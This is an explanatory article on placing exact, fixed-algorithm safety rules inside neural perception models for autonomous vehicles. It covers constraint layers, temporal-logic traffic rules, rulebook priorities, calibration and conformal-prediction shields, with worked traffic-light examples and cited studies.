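# Building exact safety rules into neural perception models

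## What it means to build a safety rule into a perception model

A perception model is a neural network that turns sensor data into a description of the scene, such as "red light, 30 metres ahead". Cars, drones and robots use perception models to interpret camera images and distance measurements from lidar, a sensor that scans its surroundings with laser pulses. The network learns to recognise things like red lights from examples, so it follows any rule about the scene only approximately. Building an exact safety rule into the model means placing a fixed algorithm inside the network's computation, so that the rule runs as its designer wrote it while the rest of the network remains learned.

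The description matters because other software acts on it. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* explains that many autonomous vehicles have a control system and a perception system, which supplies facts such as the car's distance from the centre of its lane. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes a loop of sensing, planning and acting, in which learned networks often do the sensing and more traditional software usually does the planning. Some newer driving networks go straight from sensor data to a driving command. Most of these still expose a description of the scene along the way, according to *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026).

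### From pixels to probabilities

To the network, an image is a long list of numbers: the brightness of every pixel in each colour. The list passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a table of numbers W, the weights, adds an offset b, and applies a simple function φ, often one that replaces negative values with zero:

h = φ(Wx + b)

The output h of one layer is the input of the next. The last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for every label, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. When exactly one label can be true, designers normally use the softmax, p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j), where z_i is the logit of label i. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for red, amber and green become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. When several labels can be true at once, such as "red light" and "pedestrian", the network converts each logit separately with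 the sigmoid, p_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_i)).

Some perception models output quantities instead of labels. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) deals with networks that reduce an image or lidar scan to a few "affordances" that a controller can use directly, such as the next waypoint to follow.

Training sets the weights. Engineers collect images together with the correct outputs, and define a loss ℓ that measures how far the network's output o′ lies from the correct output o. Ghosh, Mercier and colleagues (2018), in *Trusted Neural Networks for Safety-Constrained Autonomous Control*, write the task as

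minimise ℓ(o, o′) over w, where o′ = f(w, i)

with w for all the weights together and i for the input. The usual method is gradient descent. It works out, for every weight, which small change would lower the loss, moves all the weights a little that way, and repeats this many times on further batches of examples.

### Why the result only approximates a rule

Washabaugh, in *How Do Self-Driving Cars Make Decisions?*, a post on the chipmaker Nvidia's blog, contrasts such networks with manually written rules like "stop if you see red". A written rule applies wherever its condition holds. Gradient descent reduces only the average loss on the examples, which is a weaker requirement because a network can reach a very low average while getting a few inputs badly wrong. The examples also cover only a tiny fraction of the images a camera will record. Rueß and Burton add that a network may be wrong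 even on its training inputs, because training is a heuristic search, and that its behaviour under small changes to the input is uncertain.

*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes good performance on sampled tasks from "exact learning", in which a learned rule applies correctly to every well-formed input. It proves that networks can learn some graph algorithms exactly, including breadth-first search, but the theory concerns infinitely wide networks and inputs much cleaner than street scenes.

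A network can come close to meeting a rule and still miss some cases. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) replaces the lookup tables of an aircraft collision-avoidance system with neural networks, which cover 99.65% of the entries on average across 40 subsystems. A small lookup table supplies the remaining 0.35%. This works because the system has a finite list of inputs, so engineers can try them all and record every miss. They cannot do this for camera images with millions of pixels.

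Writing the whole perception model by hand would avoid the approximation, but recognition is hard to put into rules. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, to write the weights of small networks directly, with no training. The written networks played well in the video game Breakout, which takes only a few rules about the ball and the paddle. On handwritten digits, they recognised only 50% of the test images on average. A network of the same shape trained on 60,000 images recognised 97%, and comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gave 82%. Street scenes are much harder than digits. The case for exact rules inside a perception model is therefore limited to the parts that people can state as fixed algorithms, with recognition left to learning.

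### A car approaching a traffic light

Suppose a car is approaching a junction with a single traffic light. For each video frame, its perception model outputs the colour of the light, the distance d to the stop line, and an advisory speed v for the controller. Three safety rules apply.

One consistency rule is that a traffic light cannot be both red and green. If the network scores each label separately, logits of 1.2 for red and 0.3 for green become probabilities of 77% and 57%, so software that accepts every label above 50% accepts both colours. Checking this rule requires only the labels from one frame.

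The speed rule requires that the car can still stop before the line. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so at distance d from the line the rule is v ≤ √(2ad). Patiño Idarraga and colleagues use the same relation in their red-light rule. If the line is 30 metres away and the car brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, the limit is 13.4 metres per second, or about 48 km/h.

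A car that has stopped at a red light must stay put until the light is green. If a lorry hides the light for two seconds, the current image doesn't show the light, but the car must still wait. The rule needs memory, which a state machine provides. A state machine has a finite set of states and a fixed table that gives the next state for each state and input. Two states, "waiting" and "free to go", are enough here. Stopping at red puts the machine in "waiting", and every input except green keeps it there.

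The consistency and waiting rules take symbols as input, which are discrete statements about the scene such as "the light is red". The speed rule takes numbers that the network has estimated. None of these rules takes pixels as input. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (2026) takes the same approach for robots. People supply the safety rules in formal logic, and a network learns to determine from raw observations whether each statement in the rules is true.

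### Soft constraints, hard constraints and the conditional guarantee

One way to make a network respect a rule is to put the rule into the training objective. Let g be the amount by which the advisory speed exceeds √(2ad), or zero if it does not. Training then minimises

ℓ(o, o′) + λ g(o′)

where the number λ sets the importance of the rule. This is a soft constraint: a penalty that the trained network may still incur. Ghosh and colleagues tried a version of it on recordings from a car-racing simulator, with the rule that a car near the edge of the track must steer back towards the middle. They measured "danger" as the total amount by which the predicted steering broke the rule. On the simpler of their two datasets, raising λ at first lowered both the danger and the ordinary steering error. When λ became too large, training got worse. They suggest a very high λ for rules that must hold strictly,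 but their own results show why that is an unreliable way to turn a penalty into a law.

A hard constraint is a rule that the output satisfies whatever the trained weights are. One line of arithmetic at the end of the network can enforce the speed rule by outputting the smaller of v and √(2ad). The advisory speed then cannot exceed the limit computed from d. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) also distinguishes constraints that act through training from constraints that form part of the network's structure.

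That line of arithmetic is an exact module, a part of the network's computation whose function the designer fixes and training does not change. The softmax is another. Its outputs sum to one, so two colours can never both exceed 50%, and applying it to the colours of the light would be enough to enforce the consistency rule.

Whether a built-in rule is exact depends partly on the arithmetic used, because computers round numbers. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, inserted circuits for six-digit arithmetic into existing language models. In one model, the circuit gave the right answer in 99.17% of tests when it ran on 16-bit numbers, and in all of them on 32-bit numbers. *Spec2Weights* (2026) presents a method in which a language model writes small networks from a specification. Each network therefore comes with a certificate stating the inputs and arithmetic for which it is exact. Outside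 that range, the network fails without warning.

A larger limitation is that the module's input may be wrong. Suppose the stop line is 30 metres away and the network outputs 40. The module now allows 15.5 metres per second instead of 13.4. A car that brakes at the assumed rate from that speed obeys the rule as the module applies it, but stops ten metres past the line. The module guarantees only that the output obeys the rule as judged on the symbols and numbers the network supplied, whether or not they are true. *Certified Control* (2021) makes a similar point about whole vehicles. Standard safety controllers assume that sensor data has been interpreted correctly, so the argument that the vehicle is safe must also show that perception does this, which the paper calls a formidable task.

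Even a conditional guarantee prevents one class of failures. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues observe that driving networks compute facts about traffic but do not require their own commands to be consistent with them. A car can therefore run a red light that its network has detected, and an exact rule can prevent that.

### Where the fixed algorithm can sit

Designers have several places to choose from.

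| Place | What the algorithm does | At the traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| On the labels | A correcting layer checks the labels against the rules and changes them when they break one | Removes "green" when "red" has the higher score |
| On the numbers | A projection layer moves the output to the nearest point that satisfies the limits | Lowers 15 metres per second to 13.4 |
| In a recurrent state | A state machine carries its state from one frame to the next | Keeps "waiting" while a lorry hides the light |
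| In compiled weights | A compiler computes some of the network's weights from a program | Expresses the waiting table as ordinary layers |
| Outside the network | A runtime monitor, which is a separate program, checks the output and can override it | Brakes when a command would carry the car over the line |

The rows overlap. For example, a state machine or a numerical limit can be compiled into a module. The guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues runs outside the driving network but relies on the network's description of the scene, so its guarantee also depends on that description being correct.

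The Neuroexplicit Models Blog (2025) sorts models by how they combine neural and explicit components. Some are purely neural but absorb explicit knowledge during training, as with a soft constraint. Others join parts that were developed separately. A third group combines both kinds of component by design, and a network with an exact module inside it belongs to this group.

### Where the idea comes from

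The idea that artificial neurons can execute a fixed procedure predates modern deep learning. In 1991 Noga Alon, A. K. Dewdney and Teunis Ott studied how few neurons are needed to build a finite automaton, the mathematical form of a state machine. In their construction, the number of neurons grows more slowly than the number of states. In 1994 Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik translated logical rules into a network's initial weights and then trained the network on examples. The rules gave the network a head start, but training could change the weights, so the trained network was not guaranteed to follow them. A year later Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag published a proof that recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can.

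Practical compilers took much longer. Tracr, from 2023, turns programs in a small special-purpose language into weights for a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Goworek and colleagues recount that it was meant to give researchers networks with known mechanisms for testing their interpretation methods. In March 2026, *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) described a transformer whose weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set to which languages such as C compile. *Loom* (2026) notes that the network has only seven layers. Tzamos argued that compiling weights is a way to insert "structure, algorithms, and guarantees" directly into a network. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that a language model can write working weights itself, and *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) soon applied the method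 to a network that steers a real tractor.

The proposal to do this for driving perception draws on several projects rather than a single founding paper. Rueß and Burton ask whether engineers can design, from scratch, a learned component that provably satisfies a formal specification, but the approach they sketch turns the specification into a loss function, which makes it a soft constraint. THI's *Validation by Design*, a project with funding from Audi, comes closer. It aims to introduce constraints during algorithm design, for example by using deep learning to find interpretable features and then building a classifier on them that engineers can validate. The Lamarr Institute's *Plants don't walk on the street* proposes bringing general knowledge about traffic scenes into the inference of camera networks, using a logic in which statements can be partly true. The proposal takes its knowledge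 of traffic from these projects and its method of executing a rule exactly from the work on automata and compiled weights.

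## Writing a safety rule so that a machine can execute it exactly

An exact module executes a formula, so someone must first write the rule as a formula. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) divides this into two steps. Codification expresses the rule's structure in logic, using connectives such as "and", "not" and "if". Concretisation gives every term a precise meaning, for example by fixing the speed below which a car counts as "stopped". Exact modules accept four main formats, and the choice depends on whether the rule concerns labels, scores, numbers or the order of events.

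### Four formats

Rules about which labels can occur together fit into propositional clauses. A clause is a list of labels joined by "or", some of them negated, and at least one entry has to be true. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, wrote 243 clauses for the labels in a set of road videos, including

¬RedLight ∨ ¬GreenLight

where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The clause is false only when both labels are true. If-then rules fit the format too: "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist" becomes ¬Crossing ∨ Pedestrian ∨ Cyclist. Clauses let the designer exclude exactly the combinations that cannot happen. British traffic lights show red and amber together just before green, so the clause above holds in Britain, but a softmax that permits only one colour would be wrong there.

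A classifier also ranks its labels by score, and a rule can restrict the ranking. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, define a safe-ordering constraint as P ⇒ Q, where P is a condition on the network's input that a program can check and Q compares output scores. Suppose a digital map supplies the distance m to the next junction with a traffic light. Within 50 metres of it, "no light" must not be the top label:

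m ≤ 50 ⇒ (y_none < y_red) ∨ (y_none < y_amber) ∨ (y_none < y_green)

The rule leaves the choice of colour to training. It follows the pattern of a rule for aircraft collision avoidance, under which "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Nine of the ten published safety rules for that system fit the format. The tenth sets a minimum value for a score, and Leino and colleagues exclude it because doubling every score would leave the ranking unchanged. The format allows two rules to contradict each other on some input. When they do, their correcting layer abstains.

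Numerical outputs call for inequalities. *PiShield* (2024), a software package that adds rules to neural networks, reads a file with one requirement per line, either a clause or a linear inequality. With the stop line 30 metres away and gentle braking, the speed rule is the linear inequality v ≤ 13.4. If the network outputs both the speed v and the distance d, the rule links them:

v² − 2ad ≤ 0

The boundary is now a curve, but the permitted region is still convex, meaning that a straight line between any two permitted points stays inside it. Every forbidden point therefore has exactly one nearest permitted point, and a projection layer can move the output there. Some simple rules are not convex. For example, a car at an amber light should stop either before the line or beyond the junction, but the point halfway between those two places is inside the junction. A designer has to split such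 a rule into cases.

Rules about the order of events need temporal logic, which adds operators such as G, "at every moment", and U, "until". *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (2023) includes a rule of this kind for drivers who may not turn right on red. For the car at the junction, it becomes

G(stopped_at_red → (stop U green))

Standard software can translate many such formulas into a state machine, as *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) does with a rule to wait for green before entering a junction. *DeepDFA* (2026) turns such a machine into network layers. No module can enforce the whole traffic-light formula, because U ("until") usually also requires the light to turn green eventually, and a faulty light may stay red. A module can enforce only the part that a finite series of frames can violate, which is that the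 car does not move before green.

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022) point out in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that basic temporal logic cannot express a duration. They use a version that attaches time intervals to the operators. In a state machine, a duration becomes a count of frames, so a rule that the indicator must stay on for three seconds needs about 30 extra states at ten frames per second.

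### Exceptions, vague terms and rules that people break

A machine applies the formula as written, including its mistakes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, turn China's red-light law into a formula that amounts to

G(light_on_own_lane ∧ red → ¬beyond_stop_line)

where ∧ means "and". If "beyond the stop line" describes a position, the formula also forbids a car that entered on green from being in the junction when the light changes. The term has to describe the act of crossing the line.

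Exceptions written into the law are easy to add. For example, Germany has a green arrow sign that allows drivers to turn right on red after stopping. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* puts such exceptions into the "if" part of the formula, so that the ban applies only when the light is red and the exception does not hold.

Other exceptions cannot be listed in advance. Sartor and Wyner (2025), in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of a driver who moves past a red light to make room for an emergency vehicle. Human drivers understand such situations easily, but a car that follows the rule strictly could create danger. Sartor and Wyner translate parts of the UK Highway Code into logic and add the condition that "there is an exception for the vehicle" must be false. Emergency vehicles always have an exception. Any other vehicle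 can claim one while driving by supplying a justification, and a separate program determines afterwards whether the violation deserves a penalty. The formula remains exact, but it does not specify which justifications are good enough.

Each exception also adds to what the perception system must recognise. The basic rule requires the colour of the light and the position of the line. For the car to make way for an ambulance, the system must also detect that the ambulance is behind it, that the ambulance is on an emergency run and that the junction has room. Maierhofer and colleagues keep their German rules manageable by leaving out police signals, pedestrians and cyclists, among other things.

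Vague terms are a different problem, because the law often uses them on purpose. In *Smart automotive technology adherence to the law*, McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2022) explain that traffic rules for manufacturers, such as those on brakes, are precise and fairly easy to formalise, while rules for drivers use phrases such as "reasonable care and attention". These phrases can cover unforeseen circumstances and leave room to balance competing values. Liu and colleagues replace terms such as "safe distance" with thresholds from experts or statistics, which makes the rule executable but removes that flexibility.

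Different choices give very different rules. A driver must stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to stop safely if it brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025) defines the necessary gap as

d_safe = v²/2a − v_f²/2a_f + vt

where v and a are the car's own speed and braking rate, v_f and a_f are those of the vehicle in front, and t is the reaction time. If both vehicles travel at 20 metres per second and brake at 8 metres per second squared, a reaction time of half a second gives a gap of 10 metres. If the car behind can brake at only 6, the gap grows to 18 metres. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) formalises the corresponding Highway Code rule as a base stopping distance multiplied by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road and vehicle. If the base distance covers the reaction time and braking to a halt, the first car needs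 35 metres even in good conditions. A module could execute either formula exactly, and at a gap of 20 metres they would disagree.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving software, measured the effect of such choices. Its rule about staying on the correct side of the road normally applies to the car's whole outline. Applying it only to the car's centre point changed how the rulebook ranked two trajectories in 69 cases.

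Rules that people often break can be easy to write as formulas, but it is dangerous to impose them on a description of what others are doing. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" for this reason. Suppose a correcting layer enforced this rule, and the network reported a pedestrian crossing the road 20 metres from the nearest crossing. The layer would have to change the report. It might remove the label "crossing", and the car would lose the information it most needed, that the pedestrian was crossing the road. They kept only rules that every human-made label in their data satisfied. This test can also exclude sound rules. They dropped "nothing can move towards and away at once" because some of the labels contained errors. A rule about how road users should behave can still constrain the car's own outputs, such as its advisory speed.

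### When absolute rules leave only waiting

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the whole lane and the centre line is solid. The car must obey two absolute rules, never to hit anything and never to cross a solid line. It can obey both only by waiting behind the lorry, for ever if nobody moves it. Making "keep moving towards the destination" a third absolute rule would leave no permitted action. Aptiv's *Reaching Safety at Scale May Involve Some "Rule Breaking"* uses a similar case, a double-parked truck beside a solid line, to argue that autonomous vehicles must sometimes break rules.

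The usual solution is to rank the rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that nuTonomy, a self-driving company that was part of Aptiv, used for its cars. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives every possible outcome a number, with zero for full compliance and larger numbers for worse violations. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranking rule that x violates less than y does. When the ranking is complete, outcomes are compared on the highest rule first, and lower rules are used only to break ties.

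For the lorry, let the order be collisions, then staying blocked, then crossing a solid line.

| Option | Collision | Staying blocked | Crossing the solid line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the lorry | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross into the path of an oncoming car | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross when the other lane is clear | 0 | 0 | 1 |

While another car is approaching in the other lane, crossing would cause a collision, so the car waits. Once that lane is clear, neither waiting nor crossing would cause a collision, so the car crosses to end the blockage. If not crossing the solid line ranked above ending the blockage, the car would again wait forever.

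A designer could instead give each rule a weight and add up the violations. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) equates this with giving all the rules the same rank. Many small violations can then outweigh a serious one. For example, if every second of waiting adds a penalty, a long enough wait gets a larger total penalty than a collision. Chang and colleagues avoid this by counting only whether an outcome violates each rule and giving the rule a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules below it. The three rules here get weights of 4, 2 and 1. In a complete ranking, breaking one rule then always adds a larger penalty than breaking all the rules below it combined.

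This comparison is a fixed algorithm, so a module can execute it exactly. nuTonomy used it in a planner to compare whole trajectories, but a module inside a perception model could apply it to a short list of advised actions. The module would guarantee only that it follows the order of the rules. The ban on crossing a solid line would no longer be a hard constraint, because the advised action may cross the line whenever doing so better satisfies a higher-priority rule.

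The order in which rules are ranked can determine which vehicle a car hits. Censi and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for it to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side. Censi and colleagues conclude that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability after public debate, and that manufacturers should make the remaining choices. This seems right, since these priorities affect many people who never bought the car.

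Regulators would need a manageable list. Chang and colleagues calculate that their 19 rules have more than 10³⁵ possible orders, so they rank groups of rules instead. Their standard order agreed with human preferences between trajectories in about 81% of comparisons, while a typical individual agreed with the overall preference about 84% of the time. Using different orders for different scenarios raised the rule orders' agreement to 86%. For an ambulance on duty, for example, making progress might rank above keeping to the correct side of the road. A regulator would therefore have to decide both the order and when it changes.

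### Learning the boundary instead

Some researchers avoid formulas for rules that are hard to state. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers three such rules: make way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, respond correctly to a temporary layout at roadworks, and stop for a school bus. A vision-language model, which interprets images and produces text, can assess these scenes but is too slow to use during driving, so LSRE is trained beforehand on that model's assessments.

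During training, the vision-language model assesses whether the scene is unsafe, using every tenth frame from four cameras, the car's motion and the previous assessment. A second network condenses the camera images into a compact list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how it will change. A small classifier learns a boundary between safe and unsafe latent states. In operation, the system also applies the classifier to the predicted states for the next 50 frames, or five seconds, so that it can warn early.

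The last step in LSRE is a fixed rule with two thresholds. The output changes to "unsafe" when the classifier's score falls to the lower threshold and back to "safe" when the score reaches the upper one. Between the thresholds, the output keeps its previous value. This rule is a state machine with two states, so even LSRE contains an exact module.

Cheng and colleagues tested the system in CARLA, a driving simulator. LSRE classified 89.5% of frames correctly, compared with 94.1% for GPT-5-mini, a vision-language model that judged every frame. LSRE detected 94.4% of the unsafe frames, while GPT-5-mini detected 90.4%. On scenes with a different appearance and layout, for which LSRE had only ten training clips per rule, its accuracy fell to 81.3%, against 84.8% for GPT-5-mini. LSRE's warnings came an average of 2.5 seconds before the hazard. It took about 9 milliseconds per frame, while GPT-5-mini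 took 2.9 seconds over an internet connection. In half an hour of normal driving, the classifier alone raised a false alarm in 8.3% of frames, and the two-threshold rule reduced this to 1.0%.

LSRE can act on rules for which nobody has a usable formula, and it runs fast enough for a moving car. But it is not exact. It misjudges about one frame in ten even in familiar kinds of scene, and there is no formula for identifying those frames. When the law changes, engineers can replace a formula, as Liu and colleagues do without retraining their driving network, whereas a learned boundary needs new judgements and new training. Cheng and colleagues leave guarantees about the resulting driving to future work.

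The two approaches can work together. A learned classifier could supply the symbol "an ambulance needs room", and a fixed rule could use it as an exception to the red-light rule. The rule would still execute exactly, but the car would pass the red light whenever the classifier produced that symbol, even by mistake.

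## How the network's output becomes the rule's input

The red-light rule contains the term "the light is red", so the system has to determine from the camera image whether that is true. A designer could try to write this part as a formula over the pixels. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving scenes, labels its traffic lights this way, using a handwritten rule that checks whether the hue of a light's bright pixels lies in the range for red, yellow or green. In tests on 11,318 lights, the handwritten rule confused red with green in 0.40% to 1.34% of cases, depending on the part of the data. Yellow lights were harder to identify, and a looser threshold found many more of them but also mislabelled many red lights as yellow.

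This rule works because the dataset already contains an outline of every light. Without the outlines, the same range of hues would also match brake lights, shop signs and red coats. Nobody has a formula that gives a traffic light's outline at every distance and in all weather. *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) describes the general problem, which is that a camera network's inputs are not symbols, its intermediate values have no readable meaning, and its outputs name only a few kinds of object because labels are expensive.

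The symbol "the light is red" depends on several learned judgements, not only on the light's outline and colour. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) divides the task into detecting a light, recognising its state and deciding whether it applies to the car. A junction may have separate lights for traffic going straight on and traffic turning left. Some systems pick the relevant light by projecting its position from a detailed map into the image. Others choose the largest and topmost light, which often fails at complex junctions. The survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds consistency over time, because the same light requires different behaviour from one moment to the next.

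Engineers can sometimes obtain a missing symbol without retraining the network. Schwalbe and colleagues attached small classifiers to the inner layers of two already trained object detectors and trained the classifiers to find arms, legs, eyes and other body parts. They could then find people the detector had missed by checking the rule that a body part belongs to a person. The new symbols can also be wrong, because they come from learned classifiers.

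### From score to symbol

For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gave red a probability of 67%. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) warns that such numbers obey the axioms of probability but don't necessarily match how often the network is right. A network is calibrated if they do match. For example, a calibrated network's predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time (*Generalization Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

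Engineers can correct the scores with labelled images that they kept out of training. In a common method called temperature scaling, they divide all the logits by one constant before the softmax, using the constant that best fits the correct labels. With a constant of 2, the probability of red in the example falls from 67% to 51%, but red remains the most likely colour.

The size of this correction varies greatly between networks. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports errors of at most 0.03 for YOLO-family detectors in every weather condition tested. For DETR, a transformer-based detector, the error was 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night. A confidence of 90% therefore means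 very different things depending on which detector reports it, and a rule that accepts output from either must allow for this.

Next, a threshold turns the probability into a yes or no. A threshold of 50% is a common default, but it treats a missed red light and a false alarm as equally bad. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, derive a threshold from the relative cost of the two errors. Let p be the calibrated probability that a detection is real, and λ the number of false alarms the designer would accept to avoid one miss. Keeping the detection produces 1 − p false alarms on average, while discarding it has an average cost of λp. The designer should keep it when

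1 − p ≤ λp, which means p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% when λ = 1, and 1% when running a red light is as bad as 99 needless stops. The formula assumes that the network's probabilities are calibrated. If the network outputs 0.5% in situations where the light is red 5% of the time, a 1% threshold gives the rule "not red" when it should receive "red".

Past the threshold, the rule treats probabilities of 2% and 99% the same. Schwalbe and colleagues compared thresholding with fuzzy logic, which keeps truth values between 0 and 1 and can, for example, compute "A and B" by multiplying the two values. Fuzzy logic was slightly but consistently better at exposing detection errors, although a state machine needs a definite symbol as input.

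### The limit on the guarantee

Suppose that the rule is right, that the module executes it exactly, and that the car carries out the module's output. If every symbol the rule takes as input is true, the car then obeys the rule in the world. A violation can happen only when at least one symbol is wrong, so

P(violation) ≤ P(at least one symbol is wrong) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + e_k

where e_i is the chance that symbol i is wrong. The sum is valid even if the errors tend to occur together. For instance, if a network overlooks 0.2% of red lights, gets the colour wrong for 0.2% and assigns 0.1% to the wrong lane, the total is at most 0.5%.

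If the network misses 0.5% of red lights, the rule does not trigger on 50 of every 10,000 approaches to a red light. On the other 9,950, the module ensures that the car obeys the rule. The car may still stop on some of the 50, perhaps because the vehicle in front does, so 50 is an upper limit on violations. While the rule depends on the symbol "red", only better perception can lower this limit, for example to 10 if the network missed 0.1%.

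The designer can also word the rule so that a different network error causes a violation. Under "stop if the light is red", the car runs a red light when the network misses it. If the rule is "enter only if the light is green", the car waits in that situation and runs a red light only when the network wrongly reports green. But this second rule requires a map or some other source showing which junctions have lights, because otherwise the car would also wait at junctions without them.

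Numerical outputs require a tolerance, because an estimated distance is almost never exactly right. If 99.5% of the network's distance estimates are at most 10 metres too long, the module can subtract 10 metres from each estimate before it computes the speed limit √(2ad). An estimate of 40 metres then gives 13.4 metres per second instead of 15.5, which is safe even if the line is only 30 metres away. The speed rule fails in at most 0.5% of cases, but the car approaches most junctions more slowly than necessary. A formal contract on perception error can state such a tolerance for use in a proof about the whole vehicle.

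These limits apply to a single decision, but errors can build up over video frames when a rule has memory. The error rates can also be large. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined driving models that write out their reasoning before choosing a trajectory. In simulated approaches within 10 metres of a red light, ORION mentioned the light in 85.5% of steps, but named the right colour in only 54% of those. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned it in 88.5% of steps and named the right colour in 87.3% of those. A rule that took its symbol from this text would receive "red" in about 46% of steps with ORION and 77% with Alpamayo. The text is probably a worse source of symbols than a dedicated detector, because the simulator was unfamiliar to Alpamayo and a model may detect a light without mentioning it.

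Wrong symbols also distort the results of a rule that checks recorded driving. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) counted a vehicle as running a red light if it crossed the stop line while its signal was red. Violations appeared in 15.7% of the scenarios with traffic lights when the rule used the dataset's original signal states, but in only 2.9% after a new method re-estimated those states. Most of the apparent violations therefore came from errors in the original signal states.

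### Acting on a set of possible states

Conformal prediction gives the rule a set of possible states, such as the possible colours of a traffic light, instead of a single best guess. The designer chooses the probability with which the set must contain the true state.

1. Collect n labelled images that played no part in training, called calibration data. Let n be 999.
2. For each image, compute a score that measures how badly the network's output fits the true colour. A simple choice is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gave to that colour.
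3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate. With α = 1%, this is the 990th score. Call its value q.
4. For a new image, put every colour with 1 − p ≤ q into the set.

If q is 0.8, a colour needs a probability of at least 20% to enter the set. An output of 67% red, 24% amber and 9% green gives the set {red, amber}. If q is 0.95, all three colours enter.

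*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) states the guarantee that the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. This follows from how the scores rank. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990. The guarantee holds even for a badly calibrated network, although its sets may be large. The probability is an average over all images. If 2% of the images show lights at night, the sets could omit the true colour in half of those and still reach 99% overall.

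The car may then take only actions that are safe for every state in the set. If the set is {red, green}, the car must stop, because stopping is allowed under both colours but driving on is allowed only under green.

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) applied this method to an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. A simulated wheeled robot with a camera stood in for the aircraft and supplied 5,500 images. A network classified each image into one of 15 states, which combined five sideways positions with three headings. The aircraft could go straight, left or right, with a small chance that it would not move as commanded.

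A program first worked out which actions would be acceptable if perception were perfect. For every state and action, it computed the lowest achievable probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within five steps. It allowed the action if this probability was below a limit of 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on the experiment. During operation, conformal prediction turned each image into a set of possible states, and the shield permitted only actions that were allowed in every state in the set. If there was no such action, the aircraft was "stuck". For example, an aircraft that may be near either edge of the taxiway may have no safe direction.

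Scarbro and colleagues calculated the outcomes over up to 30 steps. Failure was generally less likely with the shield than with a baseline that treated the network's best guess as certain. With sets designed to contain the true state 95% of the time, the aircraft seldom got stuck and completed its run more often than with the baseline. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets were larger, and the aircraft got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with the baseline.

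Two members of the same team, Scarbro and Mangal, later measured this drawback in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026). For the comparison, they ran the taxiing task for 20 steps with a learned controller and included a shield that keeps a probability for every state and updates it after each image.

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
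| Conformal, 95% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Running probabilities | 47% | 15% | 38% |

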